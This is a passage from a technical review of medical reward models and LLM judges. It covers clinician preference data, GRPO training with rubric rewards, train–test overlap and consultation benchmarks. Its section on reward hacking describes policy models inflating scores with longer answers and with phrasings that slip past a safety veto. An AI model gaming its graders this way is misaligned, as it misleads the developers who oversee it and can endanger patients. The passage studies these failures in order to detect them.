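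The gap between the judge's scores was smaller than the gap between the clinicians' on every criterion. On most criteria it was a quarter to two fifths as large, but for harmlessness it was only 4% as large. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues therefore consider the judge unsuitable for deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. A developer who checked only overall agreement would miss this weakness, because the judge's overall choices agreed with clinicians' reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.49 when ties were excluded, compared with an average of 0.54 for individual clinicians.

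### Whether presentation counts for more than safety

Elhassan and colleagues then asked which features of an answer best predict the clinician's choice. They fitted one statistical model to differences in accuracy and harmlessness, and another to differences in length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model) / (log-likelihood of guessing)

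A value of 0 means the features are no better than a coin toss, and 1 means they predict every choice with certainty. The safety ratings reached 0.551 and the surface features 0.588. The model using safety ratings therefore gave the clinician's actual choice a typical probability of about 73%, compared with about 75% for the model using surface features. Elhassan and colleagues report no interval for this small difference.

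The surface features and the safety ratings also overlap heavily. Together they reached only 0.731, far less than their separate values would suggest if each set carried different information. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings improved the fit by 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features improved it by 0.14. Much of what makes an answer look good to a clinician is therefore correlated with what makes it safe.

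The main reason to doubt the division is that it doesn't count completeness as a safety feature. A reply about chest pain that leaves out the emergency referral is both incomplete and dangerous. In *First, do NOHARM*, omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors that models made in consultations. MOOVE's own scale gives −1 to answers that omit a key constraint. If completeness were counted as a safety feature, the safety group might well predict preferences better than length and clarity do.

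Elhassan and colleagues also found that whether a model refused to answer or sent the patient to urgent care explained almost none of clinicians' preferences (pseudo-R² 0.0002). They infer that clinicians aren't simply voting against cautious models. But both behaviours were rare, so they could not have explained many choices even if clinicians strongly disliked them. The study also relied on a program to identify these behaviours from the wording.

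*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected clinicians' stated reasons on a separate platform. Clinicians submitted their own questions and cast 1,571 votes on answers from twelve models, but only 153 votes came with a reason. About a third of these reasons mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. One clinician complained that a model had cited a reference that didn't exist, so voters do notice some false claims.

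Preferred answers on MedArena were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for formatting and for which models had written the answers, length no longer significantly predicted which answer was preferred, but bold text did. The adjustment barely changed the order of the models, which suggests that style doesn't determine the ranking. MedArena collects no safety ratings, however, so this doesn't show that higher-ranked models give safer answers. Wu and colleagues warn that a persuasive wrong answer could still win.

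### What an average hides

A model can fail most of the time in one specialty even if its average failure rate is low. Elhassan and colleagues combined the results of all models and counted an answer as dangerous if it failed on either accuracy or harmlessness.

| Specialty | Either | Accuracy failures | Harmlessness failures | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG reading | 89.9% | 86.9% | 24.4% | 1,226 |
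| Pathology | 38.2% | 36.2% | 31.2% | 1,360 |
| Reproductive health | 3.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2,084 |
| General surgery | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41 |

The ECG result conflicts with the failure rates for individual models, which range from 34.8% to 53.3%. A combined rate can't lie outside the range of the rates that make it up, yet 24.4%, 86.9% and 89.9% all do. Either the two tables cover different cases or one of them is wrong. Even the individual rates mean every vision model failed on more than a third of the ECG ratings. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 read ECGs.

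General surgery's perfect score is weak evidence of safety. If the true failure rate were 7%, a sample of 41 answers would still contain no failures about one time in 20.

Specialties also differ in how hard their questions are, judging by length. The median endocrinology question has 15 words and the median intensive care question has 92. Infectious diseases looks safe, with an average harmlessness score of 1.41, but the average falls to −0.19 for questions longer than 114 words. Only about eight of its 44 listed questions exceed even 57 words, so the negative average is based on very few cases, but it is still a good reason to collect more long questions before calling the specialty safe.

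Elhassan and colleagues report a similar pattern across all specialties, with harmlessness failures rising from 22.0% on shorter questions to 36.9% on longer ones. However, the worst of the twelve models in their main table has a failure rate of 18.0%, so neither figure can be an average over those models. An increase is plausible, but its size needs checking.

### Reporting failure rates separately

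The simplest remedy is to publish failure rates next to the preference ranking, for each criterion and specialty, with the number of answers behind each rate. This requires no change to the labels and shows how often each model fails, which a preference ranking does not. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a test in which four models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. Clinicians could still rank these models in the same order if each gave a tenth as many unsafe answers.

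Reporting preference and safety separately helps a hospital choose a model, but it doesn't correct a reward model's training data. If clinicians chose the less safe answer in 4% of pairs, the reward model will still learn from those choices.

### Reversing labels that contradict safety ratings

When a clinician chose answer A but gave B a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy, Elhassan and colleagues changed the label to make B the winner, then recalculated the ranking. Several models changed places, with more conservative ones generally moving up.

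The contradiction rates imply that this rule reverses between 4.0% and 6.1% of the fully rated comparisons. It doesn't change ties, so it can't help when both answers are equally dangerous. It also needs ratings for both answers, which most MOOVE comparisons lack.

The rule also has a problem when the two criteria disagree. Suppose answer A scores +2 for accuracy and +1 for harmlessness, while answer B scores +1 and +2. Both answers are acceptable, but the rule as described reverses the clinician's choice either way, because A scores higher for accuracy and B scores higher for harmlessness.

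*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower rule for training general-purpose models. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO reverses a pair only when the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe. Under this rule, the two acceptable answers above would keep the clinician's label. A safety veto also puts safety before preference when it ranks answers.

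Kim and colleagues report nearly 100% safety in their tests, but with more conservative answers. That caution could be a serious problem in medicine. In *IatroBench*, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harm from bad advice but 1.13 for harm from omissions. The safety label, like a safety veto, would therefore need to cover critical omissions as well as dangerous statements.

### Collecting safety labels first

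Developers can also decide what counts as harmful before anyone compares answers. *First, do NOHARM* used eight language models to propose good and bad actions for each of 100 consultation cases. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms.

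An answer then loses points for recommending a harmful action or omitting a necessary one. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating. The physicians rated short descriptions of actions, so an answer's confident tone or neat formatting could not influence them. The score also measures absolute risk, so every model in a comparison can fail.

The method requires many ratings, about 127 per case, and the list can't include every action that a future model might recommend. The grader may also count an action as missing when the answer only implies it. For a preference benchmark, a reasonable compromise would be to first rate a limited set of serious harms and critical omissions, then remove or separately label pairs in which both answers are dangerous, and use clinicians' preferences to choose between acceptable answers.

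Language models can do part of this work. *No-Harm-Jury* proposes replacing physicians with a jury of models that applies a rubric for each kind of harm, but the judge in *Fully Open Meditron* barely distinguished between answers on harmlessness. The automated grader in *First, do NOHARM* had an easier task because physicians had already rated the actions and it only had to find them in the answer. On these matches, kappa was 0.80 between the grader and physicians, compared with 0.78 between physicians.

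## Checking whether a better reward model trains a better clinical model

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers. During training, the clinical model changes its answers in response to the reward, so the reward model soon has to judge answers unlike those in the benchmark. Developers therefore also have to test the trained clinical model.

### How the reward changes the policy model

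Most recent medical projects train with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One round has four steps:

1. The policy model writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
2. The reward model or LLM judge scores each answer.
3. A program works out how far each score lies above or below the group's average. This is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the policy model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

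The usual formula is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy model writes four answers to a question about chest pain. Their average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.29.

| Answer | Reward | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.02 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.34 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.36 |

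Every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so if answer A contains one false sentence among ten good ones, the update makes the false sentence more likely too.

Only differences within the group matter, so if a judge scored every answer 0.1 too low, training would not change. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If the four rewards were 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, the best answer would have an advantage of 1.22, higher than answer A's in the table. A difference of 0.01 may be only noise in the grader, yet the policy model would learn from it as strongly as from a real difference.

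If all the rewards in a group of answers to a question are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy model learns nothing from that question. In *ConRub-Med*, the share of such groups rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the training questions to 7.7% in the third. Most of the tied groups had the maximum reward, so the rubric could no longer separate their answers.

### What training with medical rewards achieved

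*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach. Gunjal and colleagues gave each medical or scientific question its own rubric and used the verdicts on its criteria as the reward. Earlier methods needed questions with a checkable answer, such as mathematics problems.

Several medical projects followed. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model almost entirely on material from language models, which wrote the questions and rubrics and scored the answers. For each dimension, the reward model learned from a good, a medium and a poor answer, and an extra loss term was meant to keep the medium answer's score between the other two.

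The table shows what these projects achieved, in percent.

| Project | Model trained | Source of the reward | Test | Before | After | Test grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | ProMedical-RM | ProMedical-Bench | – | 76.4 | Not named |
| Lyu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B with physician-revised rubrics | HealthBench Hard | 5.2 | 22.9 | GPT-4.1 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-32B with rubrics from HealthPrinciples | HealthBench Hard | 15.0 | 33.4 | GPT-4.1 |
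| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | An LLM judge with the relevant Health-SCORE criteria | HealthBench, health data theme | – | 34.5 | GPT-4.1 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Their own reward model | HealthBench | About 43 | 62.7 | GPT-4.1 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Their own reward model | HealthBench Hard | About 24 | 44.7 | GPT-4.1 |
| *ConRub-Med* | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B with criteria that three models agreed on | HealthBench Hard | 6.3 | 39.0 | GPT-4.1 |

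Geng and colleagues report that training raised overall accuracy by 22.3% and safety compliance by 21.7%, but these figures may not describe the trained model. As a grader, ProMedical-RM beat the untrained Qwen3-8B by nearly the same margins, 22.25 points overall and 21.75 points on safety. The table of training results doesn't resolve this, because it gives no score for Qwen3-8B before training, and the trained model's scores for proficiency, excellence and safety are identical to those that another table gives for the reward model.

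The starting scores for Jin and colleagues' model are also uncertain. They report relative improvements of 45% on HealthBench and 85% on HealthBench Hard, which imply the starting scores of 43 and 24 given above. But Lyu and colleagues list Qwen3-32B at 46.1 and 12.0, so the gain on HealthBench Hard could be between about 20 and 33 points. Some of that gain may not come from the reward, because Jin and colleagues first trained the model to imitate the best answers in their data.

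A model can make large gains on HealthBench without improving much on other medical tests. *ConRub-Med* raised its model's average over six medical tests from 46.0 to 51.8, but nearly all of that increase came from HealthBench Hard. The average of the other five rose only from 53.9 to 54.3. On PubMedQA, which asks about research papers, the score fell from 76.4 to 71.8. Outside medicine, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, rose from 42.0 to 59.4, but its score for following checkable instructions about format and wording fell from 87.3 to 74.7.

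Lyu and colleagues also found uneven gains. Training Qwen3-4B on GPT-5.1's unrevised draft rubrics added 16 points on HealthBench Hard but left its medical reasoning score on another benchmark, LLMEval-Med, unchanged at 39.2. Its creative writing score rose from 13.2 to 50.5. Training on medical rubrics seems to have mainly taught the model to write fuller and better organised answers, which LLM judges score higher on any subject. Such answers can help patients, especially if the added text includes warnings, but they don't show that the model knows more medicine.

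The gain Yang and colleagues report mixes the effects of training and prompting. They placed the criteria in the policy model's prompt during training, and the same criteria improved answers from GPT-5 and o3, which had no extra training. Testing the trained model without the criteria in its prompt would show how much it had learned.

### How policy models exploit the reward

Reward hacking can start by accident. The policy model happens to write an answer that gets a higher reward than its quality justifies, and GRPO then makes such answers more likely in later groups.

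The easiest way to earn more credit is often to write more, because a longer answer can meet more criteria. When Geng and colleagues replaced the safety veto with an ordinary penalty, their policy model wrote more, and the extra credit outweighed the penalty. They don't report the answers' lengths, so it isn't clear how severe the problem was.

A related experiment merged safety and quality into a single reward. The resulting model scored slightly higher on proficiency than the one trained with separate signals (91.20% against 90.85%) but much lower on safety (81.50% against 90.26%). If those figures do describe the trained models, the small gain in proficiency was not worth the loss in safety.

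A veto blocks this route only for violations the reward model detects. ProMedical-RM missed about 13% of violations on ProMedical-Bench. If certain phrasings lead it to miss a violation, training can make those phrasings more common.

*ConRub-Med* identified another weakness. When a judge marks only whether an answer meets each criterion, a false claim scores the same as an omission, so the policy model isn't penalized for guessing. The paper therefore introduced a three-way verdict, with +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. On three criteria, an answer that gets two right and one wrong scores 2/3 under yes/no scoring but only 1/3 under the new rule, the same as an answer that gets one right and omits the other two.

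Switching from yes/no to three-way scoring raised the medical average from 49.3 to 51.5, even though rewards during training were lower (about 0.75 instead of 0.78 to 0.80). The developers see the higher rewards under yes/no scoring as a sign of reward hacking. The rewards alone can't show that, because the three-way rule gives any answer with an error a lower score than yes/no scoring would, so the higher test scores are better evidence.

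*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* remains the clearest measurement from 2026, because its model improved on HealthBench's question-specific criteria but its score on the Consensus criteria more than halved. This casts doubt on any project that reports only a higher HealthBench score. Reporting the HealthBench Consensus score too would show whether that project's model had also got worse on those criteria.

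### When training and test share a source

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, trained models on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested them on the other 1,000. Their method rewards one dimension at a time, such as accuracy and then completeness, instead of using the usual weighted sum across all dimensions. Qwen3-4B scored 71.6% with this method and 69.0% with the weighted sum.

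No test conversation appeared in the training data, but the same group of physicians wrote the criteria for both the training and test conversations. A model can earn points on new conversations by learning what these physicians usually reward, such as saying when to seek emergency care. Qwen3-32B supplied the rewards and apparently graded the test too, so the policy model could also score higher by learning Qwen3-32B's grading mistakes.

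The scores look too high. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% on HealthBench under OpenAI's grading, and the best 4-billion-parameter model from Lyu and colleagues scored 52.9%, so a model of that size probably didn't reach 71.6% by the same standard. Lan and colleagues averaged each result over five training runs, and their comparison of the two training methods is still fair because both had the same advantage.

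Yang and colleagues tried to avoid circularity by testing with the physicians' original criteria instead of their own 29. But they had condensed the 29 from those same criteria, and in describing their method they don't mention leaving out criteria from the test conversations. Their results on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with different questions and criteria, are more convincing. Health-SCORE did better there than the three simpler rewards they tried, which were a single general criterion, five fixed criteria, and rubrics written by GPT-4.1.

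The graders used in training and evaluation can overlap in less visible ways. GPT-4.1 labelled the data that trained ProMedical-RM, and it is also HealthBench's standard grader. Lyu and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B as their training judge because it matched GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of 11,446 verdicts. This is a sensible way to find a cheap judge, but if GPT-4.1 tends to miss a certain kind of error, a judge chosen for matching its verdicts may miss it too.

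### What an independent check needs

The test questions should come from a different source than the training questions, and different people should write the grading criteria for each set. A model can improve on the questions it was trained on without improving on new ones. Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate good answers to 3,000 HealthBench conversations. Its score on those conversations rose from 41% to about 52%, but its score on the remaining 2,000 showed no lasting improvement.

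The test grader should belong to a model family that neither supplied the reward nor labelled the reward model's training data. Even then, two unrelated graders may both favour long answers, so physicians should also compare the policy model's answers from before and after training, in random order and without knowing which is which. If they prefer the trained model on 60% of 200 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, enough to show a real preference. Physicians can also favour long answers, so they should mark dangerous errors separately.

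Repeating the training also matters. In *ConRub-Med*, a second judge compared answers in pairs whenever all eight in a group had the same reward. Adding this step appeared to raise the instruction-following score from 44.4 to 74.7, but the judge's verdicts affected only 90 of roughly 15,500 groups. That is probably too few to explain a 30-point gain. The developers trained each version only once, and scores on this test more likely vary a great deal from one training run to the next. If so, differences of two or three points between single runs mean very little.

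### Whether pairwise accuracy predicts the gain

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is probably only loosely connected to the quality of the clinical model it trains. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which GRPO uses, and many benchmark pairs come from two different models, whereas GRPO compares responses from a single policy model.

Training can make a rare flaw common. Suppose 2% of a policy model's answers falsely claim a medical career, and the reward model scores these answers too highly. Only about 4% of random pairs would contain such an answer, so the reward model could still reach 96% accuracy. In training, these answers would earn above-average rewards, so their share would grow with each round.

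One could test this directly by training the same policy model with several reward models of different pairwise accuracy and comparing the results on an independent test. Geng and colleagues came closest. They trained Qwen3-8B with three rewards: their own, one based on UltraMedical's labels, and one based on *Rubrics as Rewards*. Their own reward produced the best model on both HealthBench and ProMedical-Bench, and reward models built with their rubrics had also been the most accurate of the three on Medical RewardBench. The two results agree, but three rewards are too few to establish a relationship, and GPT-4.1 probably influenced both the labels and the HealthBench scores.

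Other projects changed the quality of the rubrics instead. Lyu and colleagues trained one model on draft rubrics and another on the same rubrics after physicians had revised them. The model trained on the revised rubrics scored higher on HealthBench (51.0 against 46.9). On HealthBench Hard the difference was only 1.7 points, which could be chance with 1,000 conversations. The model trained on the unrevised drafts did better on LLMEval-Med's safety and ethics questions (85.3 against 81.7), which is evidence against Lyu and colleagues' claim that the physicians made safety-critical behaviour more consistent.

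In *ConRub-Med*, two medical experts judged 99% of the criteria to be clinically relevant when three models had agreed on them, compared with about 86% when the criteria came from a single model. The model trained on the agreed criteria scored higher on HealthBench Hard (32.7, against 23.6 to 26.0) but much lower on following instructions (45.3, against 80.6 to 82.8).

Choosing relevant criteria had a much larger effect. Qwen3-8B scored 5.1% on the health data conversations when Yang and colleagues used all 29 criteria for every question, and 34.5% when they used only the relevant ones. This suggests that fixing a badly flawed reward improves the trained model, while the benefit of refining a reasonable one is harder to detect.

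A reward model may also work better for training when its scores vary more between answers, as earlier theoretical work cited by Lan and colleagues suggests. They found that adding up all the criteria reduced the variance within a group of answers to 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for single dimensions. Since GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a narrow spread should do harm mainly when the grader's noise is large relative to that spread. Developers could check this by scoring the same answers several times and comparing the variation between repeats with the variation between answers.

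### What single answers leave out

A reward for a single answer can't measure how well a model conducts a whole consultation. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 333 tasks written by clinicians. A language model plays the patient, and the model under test has 32 turns to ask questions, order examinations and record a diagnosis. To pass, it must reach the right diagnosis, complete every required action, respect any limits on those actions and ask about every topic on a hidden list.

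| Model | Correct diagnosis | All required actions completed | Required topics covered | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 18.9% |

Claude Opus 5 diagnosed nine patients in ten correctly but met every requirement in fewer than three tasks in ten. Missing actions explain most of the gap, because they alone limit its pass rate to 44.1%. The topics lower the pass rate further, because a typical task has four, and a model with a 90% chance of covering each one will cover all four only about 66% of the time.

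Failing a task doesn't always mean poor care, because the required actions reflect the judgement of the clinicians who wrote the case, and another clinician might reasonably order fewer tests. Still, a reward based only on the final diagnosis would give a careful assessment and a lucky guess the same score.

Models that perform similarly on single answers can also differ widely when they have to question a patient. When Fang and colleagues supplied a full summary of the patient's history, GPT-5.4 and two DeepSeek V4 models each diagnosed between 64% and 67% of cases correctly. When the models had to question the patient themselves, GPT-5.4 rose to 80.2%, while the DeepSeek models fell to 29.4% and 18.0%.

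Fang and colleagues then tried to teach Qwen3-4B these skills. Imitating 1,235 successful consultations by stronger models raised its pass rate on 50 new tasks from 0% to 8%, and its coverage of required topics from 39.7% to 77.5%. They continued training this model with two versions of GRPO. After 30 steps, the pass rate was 10% with a reward for the diagnosis alone and 6% with a reward for all four requirements. With only 50 tasks, neither result differs reliably from the 8% before GRPO, so the experiment doesn't show that the more complete reward was better.

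Even the complete reward misses some faults. In a case of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, the trained Qwen3-4B asked about all five required topics, completed the required actions and passed. Later in the conversation, it wrote incoherent statements to the patient, then recorded a vague diagnosis with high confidence.
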